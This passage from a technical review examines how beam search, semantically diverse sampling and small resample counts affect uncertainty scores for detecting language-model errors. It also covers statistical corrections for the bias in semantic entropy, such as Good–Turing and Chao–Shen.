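Beam search raised the average PRR of the dissimilarity score by about 0.03 and that of eccentricity, a score based on distances between answers placed as points in space, by about 0.05. Most of these gains are about as large as the margins of error or larger, although the dissimilarity score's PRR hardly changed for Qwen's base model. Across five scores and six models, no average was lower with beams, but results varied by dataset. For Gemma's base model, the dissimilarity score's PRR rose from 0.545 to 0.604 on ARC-Challenge but fell from 0.626 to 0.611 on HotpotQA.

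The results for Gemma's instruct version suggest that relying on agreement alone is risky. Mean token entropy did better than the dissimilarity score, even when that score used beam search, and it required a fraction of the computation. Since beam search already requires token probabilities, anyone who can use it can also compute CoCoA.

Semantic entropy also improved, from 0.401 to 0.472 for Gemma's base model, but the formula changed along with the candidates. For random samples, Fadeeva and colleagues averaged $-\log P(c)$ over the meaning clusters, weighting each equally. For beams, they weighted each cluster by its probability, as the definition of entropy requires. The equal-weight version can assign higher uncertainty to more consistent answers. It gives 1.20 when ten samples split nine to one, but 0.69 when they split five to five. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the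 better formula.

The number of candidates mattered less for beam search than for random sampling. Fadeeva and colleagues tried every number from 1 to 15 on TriviaQA with Gemma's base model. Beam search had a higher PRR from two candidates onwards and came close to its best with three to five, while random sampling improved slowly and stayed lower. With only one candidate, a random sample is more informative, because beam search is then the same as greedy decoding, so the scored answer is compared with itself and the dissimilarity is almost zero.

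On other tasks, more beams can even make uncertainty scores less reliable. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026) studied programs that turn a sentence into a graph of its meaning. Most scores ranked the outputs best with three beams and got worse as the number rose, with the sharpest drop between five and eight. The exception was a score based on shared words, which improved slightly with more beams.

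These results concern agreement between candidates, whereas Hashimoto and colleagues used beam search to produce the scored answer itself and judged that answer by its own token probabilities. For Llama 3 8B after preference training, the log-probability score had a PRR (multiplied by 100) of 22.9 with beam search and 20.8 with greedy decoding on TriviaQA. On German-to-English translation, with quality measured by word overlap with a reference, the PRR dropped from 59.6 with greedy decoding to 31.4 with beam search. A decoding method can thus make a likelihood score less reliable on one task, but this comparison does not test how well the method's candidates measure agreement.

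### Diverse and hybrid beams

The best beams are often near-duplicates that differ by a word. Diverse beam search divides them into groups and makes later groups avoid the tokens that earlier groups chose. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the score of a token $y_t$ in group $g$ as

$$\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \lambda \sum_{h=1}^{g-1} \text{overlap}(y_t, Y_h)$$

Here $Y_h$ contains the tokens that an earlier group $h$ has chosen, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty for repeating them. The penalty depends on tokens rather than meaning, so a group can avoid it by rephrasing the same answer.

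Fadeeva and colleagues also tested a hybrid that combines $B$ beams with $M - B$ random samples, which exclude the beams' texts. Each beam is weighted by its own probability, and the random samples share the remaining probability. This removes the bias of plain beam search, at least for the dissimilarity score, because the random samples estimate $d_{\text{out}}$. Random error remains only in the part of the score that comes from outside the beam. In the earlier counterexample, if five beams held the 85% that agrees, five random samples from the remainder would all disagree, and the hybrid would return the exact score of 0.15.

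The table shows the PRR of the dissimilarity score with ten candidates on 500 questions per dataset. The ranges cover eight settings of diverse beam search and every hybrid with one to nine beams.

| Method | Gemma, TriviaQA | Llama, TriviaQA | Gemma, CoQA | Llama, CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, $T = 1$ | 0.742 | 0.599 | 0.465 | 0.431 |
| Beam search | 0.771 | 0.623 | 0.561 | 0.502 |
| Diverse beam search | 0.753–0.770 | 0.591–0.631 | 0.493–0.547 | 0.395–0.466 |
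| Hybrid | 0.757–0.784 | 0.597–0.655 | 0.503–0.551 | 0.386–0.519 |

Diverse beams brought no clear benefit, and they made eccentricity much worse for Llama on TriviaQA. Its PRR fell from 0.581 with ordinary beams to between −0.153 and −0.026, which is worse than rejecting answers at random. The best hybrid beat plain beam search in three of the four columns, but with a different number of beams each time. For Llama on CoQA, the PRR was 0.519 with three beams and 0.436 with four, a difference that looks like chance. Fadeeva and colleagues recommend plain, probability-weighted beam search as the default, which is sensible because 500 questions are too few to support firm conclusions.

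### Long answers and closed models

The advantage of beam search shrinks as answers get longer. Fadeeva and colleagues sorted the TriviaQA and CoQA questions into five groups by answer length and found a clear gain for the shortest answers but almost none for answers of about seven tokens or more. Random samples repeat each other less at that length, so there are fewer duplicates for beam search to avoid.

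The beams also cover less of the probability when answers are long. If a 100-token answer has a favoured token with probability 0.9 at every step, the single most probable text has a probability of about 0.00003. Ten beams together hold less than 0.03%, and they differ in only a token or two, so they would nearly all agree even if the model could have written something quite different from the start. No experiment by Fadeeva and colleagues went beyond 20 tokens. The same problem arises when a model writes out its reasoning first, even if its final answer is one word.

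Beam search also requires access that many commercial services do not give. The program must receive several possible next tokens with their probabilities and be able to continue from any of them. When Pawar and colleagues requested five candidates per token from GPT-5.4, its interface returned one. Fadeeva and colleagues suggest that observed frequencies could replace the missing probabilities, but measuring them requires returning to random sampling, which produces repeated answers.

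Obtaining the candidates adds almost no computation if the system already uses beam search to write its answers. A system that uses greedy decoding has to extend ten partial answers instead of one, which takes roughly as much computation as generating ten random samples.

### Steering towards a different meaning

Beam search guarantees different texts, but they may all mean the same. Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation*, look for different meanings on purpose. An earlier version of the paper, *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models* (2024), describes the method, SDLG, in detail:

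1. Generate a first answer.
2. Give an entailment classifier that answer paired with itself, and compute which changes to its tokens would turn the verdict from "entails" to "contradicts".
3. Score every possible replacement of one token by another. The score is the average of three numbers: how much the original token matters to the meaning, how far the replacement would push the meaning towards a contradiction, and how probable the language model finds the replacement at that point.
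4. Take the replacement with the highest score, keep the text before it, and let the model write the rest.
5. Return to the first answer and use the next-best replacement, until there are enough answers.

In the paper's example, the first answer to the question of who proposed the theory of relativity is "Albert Einstein did." SDLG replaces "Einstein" with "Schweitzer". An uncertain model might then generate an answer crediting Schweitzer with the theory. A model that has learned the fact can still generate a correct answer, for instance that Schweitzer didn't propose it but Einstein did. That answer has the same meaning as the original, so the replacement adds no disagreement.

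Forced answers appear more often than the model would produce them, which calls for importance weights. The model would normally write answer $y$ with probability $p(y)$. SDLG inserts one token, $y_t$, with certainty, so that token's probability drops out of the product:

$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)}{p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)}, \qquad \frac{p(y)}{q(y)} = p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

The weight is the probability of the forced token. If the model gave "Schweitzer" a 2% chance, the resulting answer gets a weight of 0.02. The derivation assumes that SDLG would have changed the same position no matter which first answer it started from, which Aichberger and colleagues call a strong assumption.

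SDLG was tested on OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, using ten answers per question. The table shows the AUROC of semantic entropy, averaged over four model sizes. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and its answers are whole sentences.

| Dataset | Random, 2023 formula | Random, revised formula | Diverse beams, revised formula | SDLG, revised formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
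| TruthfulQA | 0.452 | 0.847 | 0.733 | 0.921 |
| CoQA | 0.736 | 0.758 | 0.711 | 0.758 |
| TriviaQA | 0.806 | 0.824 | 0.827 | 0.831 |

The 2023 formula, from the code for *Semantic Uncertainty*, gives every cluster equal weight, as in the nine-to-one example above. The revised formula weights clusters by probability and takes the logarithm before rescaling the cluster probabilities to sum to one. This adds $-\ln S$ to the entropy, where $S$ is the total probability of the collected texts, so a question scores higher if the model's probability lies mostly on texts the search did not find.

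On TruthfulQA, this change of formula accounts for far more of the improvement than SDLG does. SDLG adds 0.07 there, less than 0.01 on TriviaQA, and nothing on CoQA. The random samples were a strong baseline because Aichberger and colleagues tuned the sampling temperature separately for each dataset.

SDLG did find more distinct meanings than random sampling, producing 19% more clusters on CoQA after two answers and 74% more after ten. The AUROC did not change, which suggests that the extra meanings were mostly improbable and so carried little weight. SDLG also reuses the start of the first answer, which cut the computation by at least 15% on TruthfulQA, 21% on TriviaQA and 33% on CoQA.

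### Penalising repeated meanings

SDLG compares each new answer only with the first, so two later answers can still repeat each other. *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling* (Park and Cho, 2025) compares each new answer with all earlier ones while the model is writing it. For every candidate token, an entailment classifier trained on unfinished sentences estimates how closely the text so far matches the most similar earlier answer, and the sampler lowers the token's score in proportion. Importance weights then correct for this steering, and a further adjustment reduces the random error they introduce.

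Park and Cho also reran the older methods with 16 answers per question. Their results for Llama 3 8B Instruct extend the comparison beyond OPT:

| Dataset | Random, $T = 1$ | Diverse beams | SDLG | Park and Cho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| AmbigQA | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

These AUROC values vary by about 0.02 to 0.08 between subsets of 200 questions, so the order within a row is often uncertain. The SDLG column may also understate how well that method performs. OPT divides text into tokens the same way as the entailment classifier, but Llama does not, and Park and Cho suspect that their simple workaround for this mismatch weakened SDLG. Neither study tested ordinary beam search with probability weights, the version that worked best for Fadeeva and colleagues.

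Park and Cho's steered sampler must finish one answer before it starts the next, so 16 answers take about 16 times as long as one, whereas random samples can be generated in parallel. The weights also make each answer less informative. By the usual measure of effective sample size, the 16 weighted answers were equivalent to at least 6.4 unweighted ones.

Another approach is to retrain the model so that its answers vary more. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) does this because instruction-trained models may vary their answers too little even when they are uncertain. The resamples then come from the retrained model, so their disagreement is a useful warning only if it is still higher on the questions that the original model gets wrong.

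Like changing the temperature, finding more meanings does little to detect confident errors. Pawar and colleagues say that SDLG may provide limited evidence when the same wrong meaning keeps recurring. Even if the search finds the true answer, correct weights give it little influence on the score.

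## Random error in agreement scores from few samples

Unlike beam search, random sampling gives a somewhat different score each time, even if the model, question and settings stay the same.

### The standard error of an agreement score

Suppose each resample either agrees with the scored answer or does not, and the model's chance of agreeing is $p$. Count agreement as 1 and disagreement as 0. A single resample then has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)$. The variances of independent draws add up, so the average over $N$ resamples, $\hat p$, has variance $p(1-p)/N$. Its standard error is the square root:

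$$SE(\hat p) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

For $p = 0.7$, the standard error of $\hat p$ is about 0.20 with $N = 5$ resamples, 0.14 with $N = 10$ and 0.10 with $N = 20$. Halving it takes four times as many resamples. The dissimilarity score is $1 - \hat p$, so it has the same standard error. With ten resamples, the score for a question whose true dissimilarity is 0.3 is off by 0.2 or more about 30% of the time.

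These errors matter when they change the order of two questions. In the earlier examples, the most likely answers to the known and guessed questions have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. If those are the scored answers, five resamples put the questions in the wrong order 3% of the time and give them the same score 10% of the time. With ten resamples, these figures drop to 1% and 2%. Questions with closer probabilities are harder to separate. If the second probability were 0.7, five resamples would reverse the order 10% of the time and produce a tie 24% of the time.

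For graded similarities, the variance of a single similarity, $\sigma^2$, replaces $p(1-p)$. Since $\sigma^2$ is at most 1/4, the standard error cannot exceed 0.16 at $N = 10$, and it is often much smaller. If half the resamples have a similarity of 0.9 and half 0.5, the mean is again 0.7, but the standard error at $N = 10$ is only 0.06. A smaller standard error does not necessarily improve detection, because a similarity function that gives 0.6 even to contradictory answers has little random error but also narrows the gap between right and wrong answers.

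### Averages over all pairs

Some scores average the dissimilarity over every pair of resamples and ignore the scored answer. Ten resamples form 45 pairs, but each resample belongs to nine of them, so one odd answer can raise nine terms at once. The variance of the average over distinct pairs is

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\Big[2(N-2)\,\zeta_1 + \zeta_2\Big]$$

where $\zeta_2$ is the variance of a single pair's dissimilarity and $\zeta_1$ is the covariance between two pairs that share a resample. For two meanings with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, $\zeta_2$ is 0.244 and $\zeta_1$ is 0.034, which gives a standard error of 0.13 at $N = 10$. Treating the 45 pairs as independent would give 0.07, little more than half the true figure.

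The version that Fadeeva and colleagues test also pairs each resample with itself. If identical texts have a dissimilarity of zero, these pairs lower the average by a fifth at $N = 5$ and a tenth at $N = 10$. The ranking stays the same if every question has the same number of resamples, but a threshold chosen at one $N$ will not suit another.

Semantic entropy also has random error, separate from its downward bias in small samples. On the known question, the plug-in estimate from ten resamples has a standard deviation of about 0.25, while the true entropy is 0.39. Reducing the bias can increase the random error. In *SENECA*, McCabe and Huang (2026) simulated ten draws from each of 72 distributions. When there were more possible categories than draws, the estimators with the least bias tended to have the highest variance.

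### Disagreement that never appears

If one meaning has probability $p$, the probability that all $N$ resamples have that meaning is $p^N$. The last column shows how many resamples are needed for at least a 95% chance of seeing another meaning.

| Probability of the main meaning | $N = 5$ | $N = 10$ | $N = 20$ | Resamples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 29 |
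| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 59 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 299 |

When every resample agrees, putting $\hat p = 1$ into the standard error formula gives zero, which wrongly suggests that the score is exact. A better guide is the lowest $p$ that gives unanimous agreement at least 5% of the time, $0.05^{1/N}$. For five resamples this is 0.55, so five identical answers are compatible with a model whose resamples would disagree almost half the time. The value rises to 0.74 for ten resamples and 0.86 for twenty.

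Very small samples also make repeated errors and guesses harder to tell apart. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) drew three answers per question and called an error high-agreement if more than half matched. The guessed question's top answer has a probability of exactly 0.5, so the question belongs in the low-agreement group. But at least two of three draws match 82% of the time, which would put it in the high-agreement group.

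To check their labels, Darshan and colleagues drew 18 answers to each of 150 questions from LLaDA 8B, a model that fills in a text over many passes instead of writing it from left to right. The share of the most common answer in a single set of three differed from its share among all 18 by about 0.14 on average. The high- or low-agreement label stayed the same for about 79% of the questions the model got wrong. This comparison probably understates the error because the sets of three came from the same 18 answers.

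Chance agreement also affects comparisons between the two groups. If the same resamples are used to place a question in the high-agreement group and to compute its uncertainty score, a chance match affects both. Darshan and colleagues avoided this by using nine answers to assign the groups and the other nine to compute the scores. Low-agreement errors were still clearly easier to detect on TriviaQA and HotpotQA. On PopQA, a set of questions about less popular subjects, the gap in AUROC was only 0.02 when the score measured differences in meaning.

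### Ties and jumps in the threshold

Five resamples can form clusters in only seven ways, so the plug-in estimate can take only seven values:

| Cluster sizes | Entropy | Known question | Guessed question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 59% | 3% |
| 4, 1 | 0.50 | 33% | 19% |
| 3, 2 | 0.67 | 4% | 27% |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.95 | 4% | 23% |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.05 | 1% | 28% |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.33 | 0% | 0% |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.61 | 0% | 0% |

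(The last two rows need at least four meanings, and these questions have three.) Ten resamples can produce 42 different combinations of cluster sizes. A dissimilarity score based on yes-or-no agreement can take even fewer values, six at $N = 5$ and eleven at $N = 10$.

Many questions therefore tie, especially at zero. AUROC counts a tie between a wrong and a right answer as half a success. If 60% of wrong answers and 80% of right ones score zero because all their samples fall in one cluster, then 48% of the pairs tie, and in another 12% the wrong answer has the lower score. Even if the detector orders all the other pairs correctly, its AUROC is only 0.64.

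*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) separately evaluates cases where all sampled answers fall into a single cluster. Semantic entropy is zero in all of these cases, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. About 44% of Qwen3-8B's single-cluster answers were wrong on a Chinese question set, and about 25% were wrong on TriviaQA. The paper's own score, which uses the model's raw token scores, reached an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67 on single-cluster cases.

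Ties cause particular trouble when a user can tolerate few false alarms. Suppose each resample agrees with a right answer 90% of the time and with a wrong one 50% of the time. The user flags an answer when enough resamples disagree:

| $N$ | Disagreements needed | False alarms | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 8.1% | 81% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.9% | 50% |
| 10 | 3 | 7.0% | 95% |
| 10 | 4 | 1.3% | 83% |
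| 20 | 5 | 4.3% | 99% |
| 20 | 6 | 1.1% | 98% |

With five resamples and a 5% limit on false alarms, the user must flag only answers with at least three disagreements, which catches only half the errors. This rule produces fewer false alarms than the limit allows, but lowering the threshold to two would exceed the limit. Also flagging a random 57% of the answers with exactly two disagreements would bring false alarms up to 5% and catch 68% of the errors, but it would treat answers with identical scores differently. Token probabilities, where available, are a better way to break the ties.

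Real questions vary in agreement probability, so the percentages in the table are only illustrative. But the jumps will occur on any set of questions, because the score has so few possible values.

### From one question to AUROC

AUROC compares scores across many questions, so the effect of random error depends on how much the questions themselves differ. A simple model shows the relationship. Let $D$ be the gap between the mean scores of wrong and right answers, $b$ the variance between questions within each group, and $w$ the variance of a single resample's score within one question. With $N$ resamples, each group's scores have variance $b + w/N$. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the difference between a random wrong answer's score and a random right one's is also normal, with mean $D$ and twice that variance. The chance that this difference is positive is

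$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{D}{\sqrt{2\,(b + w/N)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Rosner, Tworoger and Qiu (2015), in *Correcting AUC for Measurement Error*, give the general form of this equation for medical tests, where the random error comes from laboratory measurements and day-to-day variation in patients.

With the invented values $D = 0.30$, $b = 0.05$ and $w = 0.20$, the model gives:

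| $N$ | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.81 |
| Unlimited | 0.83 |

Going from one resample to five adds 0.10, while going from ten to twenty adds only 0.02. Extra resamples help less and less because they shrink $w/N$ but not $b$. The ceiling is below 1 because some wrong answers have consistent resamples and some right answers have inconsistent ones.

The model assumes that resamples are independent and that $b$ and $w$ are the same for right and wrong answers. It also assumes that $w$ is the same for every question, although $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and only 0.05 at $p = 0.95$. Real scores cannot go below zero, and many are exactly zero, so a normal distribution fits them poorly. The invented variances are also slightly too large for a score between 0 and 1. If the two group means were 0.35 and 0.65, $b + w$ could be at most 0.23. The table illustrates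 diminishing returns and is not a prediction of any particular detector's performance. Pawar and colleagues found no consistent rise in AUROC between 3 and 20 resamples.

A constant error does less harm than a random one. *Non-differential measurement error does not always bias diagnostic likelihood ratios*, a simulation study of tests for infection, found that random error pulled the AUROC towards 0.5, while shifting all results by the same amount had little or no effect. But the threshold would have to move by that amount too.

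The model can also be run backwards to estimate the ceiling from an observed AUROC. Rosner and colleagues describe a formula by Faraggi that becomes, in this notation,

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}_\infty) = \Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}_N)\,\sqrt{1 + \frac{w}{Nb}}$$

The spread of the similarities within each question estimates $w$. The variance of the average scores within the right or wrong group estimates $b + w/N$, so subtracting $w/N$ leaves an estimate of $b$. In the example, correcting an AUROC of 0.76 at $N = 5$ this way recovers the ceiling of 0.83. Such estimates need caution because Rosner and colleagues found in simulations that confidence intervals based on normal distributions were unreliable when the data were skewed, as agreement scores usually are.

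### Run-to-run variation and small test sets

An AUROC measured on a few hundred questions is also uncertain because different questions would have given a different result. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates these sources for ordinary accuracy scores. Prediction noise comes from drawing new answers to the same questions, and data noise from the choice of questions. Their variances add up to the total:

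$$\text{total variance} = \text{data variance} + \text{prediction variance}$$

Averaging over more answers reduces only the prediction variance. Repeating an experiment on the same questions also measures only this variance, so results can look stable across runs and still change on a new set of questions.

The same distinction applies to AUROC, but the number of resamples also affects its expected value. Random errors on individual questions lower that value, even though they partly cancel in the AUROC's run-to-run variation. In the model above, testing more questions at $N = 5$ therefore gives a more precise estimate of 0.76, not of the ceiling of 0.83.

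Ciosek and colleagues measured run-to-run variation by generating 100 answers to each of 1,000 questions per dataset and repeatedly drawing small sets of resamples from them. They tested on 800 of those questions. For Llama 2 on TriviaQA, the plug-in estimate had an AUROC of 0.670 ± 0.012 with two resamples and 0.734 ± 0.007 with five (margins are 1.96 standard errors). The log-likelihood of the scored answer, which stays the same between runs, has a margin of zero, so the margins exclude uncertainty about the choice of questions.

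Across all twelve combinations of model and dataset, the average margin for the plug-in estimate falls from 0.015 at $N = 2$ to 0.009 at $N = 5$. This reduction by a factor of 1.6 matches the $\sqrt{5/2}$ expected from the standard error formula. If these margins describe an average over several runs, a single run will vary more.

The choice of questions adds more uncertainty than the resampling does. With 800 questions, half of them answered wrongly, an AUROC of 0.73 has a margin of about 0.035, five times the margin of 0.007 for Llama 2 on TriviaQA. The larger margin already includes the randomness of the resamples, because each question's score contains its own random error. McCabe and colleagues' confidence intervals for AUROC also include this randomness. They compute the intervals with DeLong's method, a standard formula based on the spread of scores across questions.

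Published error margins can measure different things. For Gemma's base model, Fadeeva and colleagues give their average PRR a margin of 0.021 with random samples and 0.022 with beam search. The beam-search margin cannot come from redrawing answers, so it presumably reflects the choice of questions. *BEACON* (2026), which describes a trained detector, reports an AUROC of 0.794 with a bootstrap interval of 0.763 to 0.825, and a standard deviation of 0.010 over five random seeds. The seeds changed how the questions were split into training and test sets, so the standard deviation does not measure the effect of redrawing answers either.

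Results are less certain when a test set has few right or few wrong answers, even if the whole set is large. In *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026), the standard deviation over five runs reached 0.052 on one dataset, where the test set contained only about 280 correct responses. If a threshold flags 3% of 200 right answers, the estimated false-alarm rate is based on only six flagged answers and has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) measured how many hallucinations detectors caught at a 10% false-alarm rate, with 20 samples per question. The results varied more when that rate was estimated from fewer held-out examples.

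Individual verdicts can change between runs even when the AUROC is stable. Suppose a system flags an answer when at least three of ten resamples disagree with it, and for one question the true chance that a resample disagrees is 0.3. The system flags that answer 62% of the time, so two runs give opposite verdicts 47% of the time. Across many questions, these changes largely cancel out in the AUROC, but a user who asks only that question gets whichever verdict that run produces.

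Developers can measure both kinds of variation by drawing 20 resamples per question and dividing them at random into two sets of ten. The difference between the two AUROCs measures the run-to-run variation at $N = 10$, and the share of answers flagged in only one set is how often verdicts change. Repeating the random split gives a steadier estimate without generating more text. The two sets must not overlap, since shared answers would make the runs look more alike than they are.

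## Meanings the sample misses, and the bias this causes

Random error can push an agreement score up or down, so it averages out over repeated runs. The plug-in estimate of semantic entropy also has a bias, which averaging does not remove. The estimate is too low on average because a small sample makes the model's answers look more concentrated than they are, and a meaning that never appears in the sample adds nothing to the estimate.

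### Why the plug-in estimate is too low

Suppose a model gives two meanings with equal probability and the user draws two resamples. The true entropy is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Half the time the resamples differ and the estimate is correct; otherwise they match and the estimate is zero. The estimate averages about 0.35, which is too low because no sample can give a value above 0.69 to offset the zeros.

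When the probabilities are uneven, a single sample can overestimate the entropy, but the average estimate is still too low. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) proves this with Jensen's inequality. The observed frequencies are right on average, but the curve $-p \ln p$ bends downwards, so chance variation in a frequency lowers the average value of its term.

The size of the bias follows from splitting the estimate into two sums. With $\hat p_c$ for the observed frequency of a meaning and $p_c$ for its true probability,

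$$\hat H = -\sum_c \hat p_c \ln p_c \;-\; \sum_c \hat p_c \ln\frac{\hat p_c}{p_c}$$

The sum on the left averages to the true entropy, because $\hat p_c$ averages to $p_c$. The sum on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed and true distributions. It is never negative, and its average is exactly the amount by which the estimate falls short. When the frequencies are close to the true probabilities, it is roughly $\sum_c (\hat p_c - p_c)^2 / 2p_c$. Each squared difference averages $p_c(1-p_c)/N$, so for $K$ meanings

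$$\text{bias} \approx -\sum_c \frac{1-p_c}{2N} = -\frac{K-1}{2N}$$

For three meanings and ten resamples, this is $-0.10$. On the known question from the earlier examples, the plug-in estimate averages 0.29 over all possible samples of ten, while the true entropy is 0.39. On the guessed question, the estimate averages 0.92, while the true entropy is 1.03.

Using token probabilities does not remove the bias. McCabe and colleagues found that the probability-weighted estimate is too low by about as much as the plug-in estimate, because it also leaves out every meaning the resamples missed.

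### When the approximation fails

The formula works only when there are many more resamples than meanings. With 50 equally likely meanings, the true entropy is 3.91, and ten resamples give a plug-in estimate of 2.18 on average. The bias is $-1.73$, but the formula gives $-2.45$, so adding 2.45 to the estimate would overshoot the true entropy. *Does Dirichlet Prior Smoothing Solve the Shannon Entropy Estimation Problem?* (2015) gives a bound that holds for any sample size. On average, the estimate falls short by at most $\ln(1 + (K-1)/N)$, which is 1.77 here, close to the actual 1.73.

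In practice the user does not know $K$. *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator* (2008) describes the Miller–Madow correction, which uses the number of observed meanings $k$ instead of $K$ and adds $(k-1)/2N$ to the plug-in estimate. Ten resamples from the 50 meanings include about nine of them, so the correction adds only 0.41 and leaves the estimate 1.32 too low. The 2015 paper gives a tighter error guarantee for a version that uses the true $K$, but only when $N$ is at least $15K$, or 45 resamples for three meanings.

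Paninski (2003) warned that "bias-corrected" estimates can still be biased when data are scarce, and that standard confidence intervals can drastically understate the error. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) gives an example from another application, estimating mutual information, which is calculated from entropies. With too few data, the Miller–Madow correction produced impossible negative values. In the most sparsely sampled cases, other corrections gave plausible values that barely differed from the uncorrected one, so the failure could not be seen from the output.

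No formula can remove the bias for every distribution, because the expected value of any score computed from $N$ draws is a polynomial in the probabilities of the meanings, and entropy is not a polynomial.

### Estimating the missing mass

Ecologists call this the unseen-species problem. After catching some insects and sorting them by species, they must estimate how many species remain uncaught. Here, meanings take the place of species. If a model's answers have five possible meanings, with probabilities in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, ten resamples will miss one of them on average.

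The missing mass is the total probability of the meanings that did not appear. The Good–Turing estimate of it is

$$\hat M = \frac{f_1}{N}$$

where $f_1$ is the number of singletons, meanings that appeared exactly once. To see why, set aside one resample and check whether its meaning occurs among the others. It is new to them only if it is a singleton. The share of singletons is therefore the share of resamples that would have been a surprise, given all the rest. For cluster sizes of 6, 2, 1 and 1, the estimated missing mass is 0.2, and the estimated coverage, the probability of the meanings that did appear, is 0.8.

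Because each resample is compared with only $N-1$ others, the estimate is slightly too high on average, by at most $1/N$. The random error is a bigger problem. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a bound on the total error that holds with probability at least $1-\gamma$:

$$|M - \hat M| \le \frac{1}{N} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{N}}$$

At $N = 10$ and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is 1.7. The missing mass cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative at this sample size. Reducing the right-hand side to 0.1 takes about 2,600 draws.

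For the known question, every answer has the main meaning in 35% of samples of ten. The true missing mass is then 0.10, but the estimate is zero because there are no singletons. The estimate can also be too high. If a very rare answer turns up once among ten, the estimate is 0.1 even if nothing else is missing.

### The Chao–Shen correction

Anne Chao and Tsung-Jen Shen proposed their entropy estimator in 2003 as a measure of ecological diversity. *Bayesian Entropy Estimation for Countable Discrete Distributions* (2013) describes it as a combination of estimated coverage with the Horvitz–Thompson method from survey statistics. It multiplies each observed frequency by the estimated coverage, $\hat C = 1 - \hat M$, to leave room for the missing meanings. It then divides each meaning's entropy term by that meaning's chance of appearing in $N$ draws:

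$$\hat H_{CS} = -\sum_{c} \frac{\tilde p_c \ln \tilde p_c}{1 - (1-\tilde p_c)^N}, \qquad \tilde p_c = \hat C\,\hat p_c$$

A meaning with a 50% chance of appearing thus counts twice, once for itself and once for a similar meaning that the sample probably missed. For counts of 6, 2, 1 and 1 the calculation is:

| Count | Frequency | Scaled, $\tilde p$ | $-\tilde p \ln \tilde p$ | Chance of appearing | Contribution |
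|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.352 | 0.999 | 0.353 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.293 | 0.825 | 0.355 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.202 | 0.566 | 0.357 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.202 | 0.566 | 0.357 |

The total is 1.42, compared with 1.09 for the plug-in estimate and 1.24 with the Miller–Madow correction. Most of the increase comes from the division, since the result would still be 1.37 without the scaling by coverage.

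If all ten answers differ, the estimated coverage is zero and the formula is undefined. McCabe and Huang used a software library that handles this case by counting one fewer singleton. The estimate is then 4.82, more than twice the plug-in value of 2.30.

The correction also treats every singleton as evidence of further unseen meanings, even if it is garbled text or a clustering mistake. The earlier counts of 7, 1, 1 and 1 came from a known fact with three garbled resamples, and the plug-in estimate could not distinguish them from the Sotorasib counts of 5, 4 and 1, which came from a guess. Chao–Shen gives 1.43 for the garbled sample and 1.09 for Sotorasib, so the known fact now looks more doubtful than the guess.

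McCabe and colleagues compared their automatic clustering with a person's sorting of the same answers by meaning. On questions where the person put all the answers into one group, the clustering still separated 11% of the pairs. They note that false splits can raise an entropy estimate, so the complete procedure may overestimate entropy even though the plug-in formula underestimates it.

### A hybrid estimate of the number of meanings

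McCabe and colleagues start from the number of possible meanings, which they call the semantic alphabet size. Dividing the observed number $k$ by the Good–Turing coverage gives

$$\hat S_{GT} = \frac{k}{1 - f_1/N} = \frac{kN}{N - f_1}$$

For counts of 6, 2, 1 and 1 this is $4 \times 10/8 = 5$, which suggests one unseen meaning. The formula would be exact only if all meanings were equally likely, because it treats the share of probability covered as the share of meanings seen. But if one meaning has probability 0.8 and twenty others have 0.01 each, a sample with counts of 8, 1 and 1 covers 82% of the probability but only 3 of the 21 meanings, and the formula estimates a total of 3.75.

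They combine this with a graded count that Lin and colleagues introduced. It treats the answers as points in a network and links each pair with a strength equal to the average of the two entailment probabilities. The count is

$$U_{EigV} = \sum_i \max(0,\, 1-\lambda_i)$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the network's normalised Laplacian, a matrix that describes how the points hang together. If the answers fall into $k$ perfectly separate groups, the sum is $k$. Partial similarity gives values in between.

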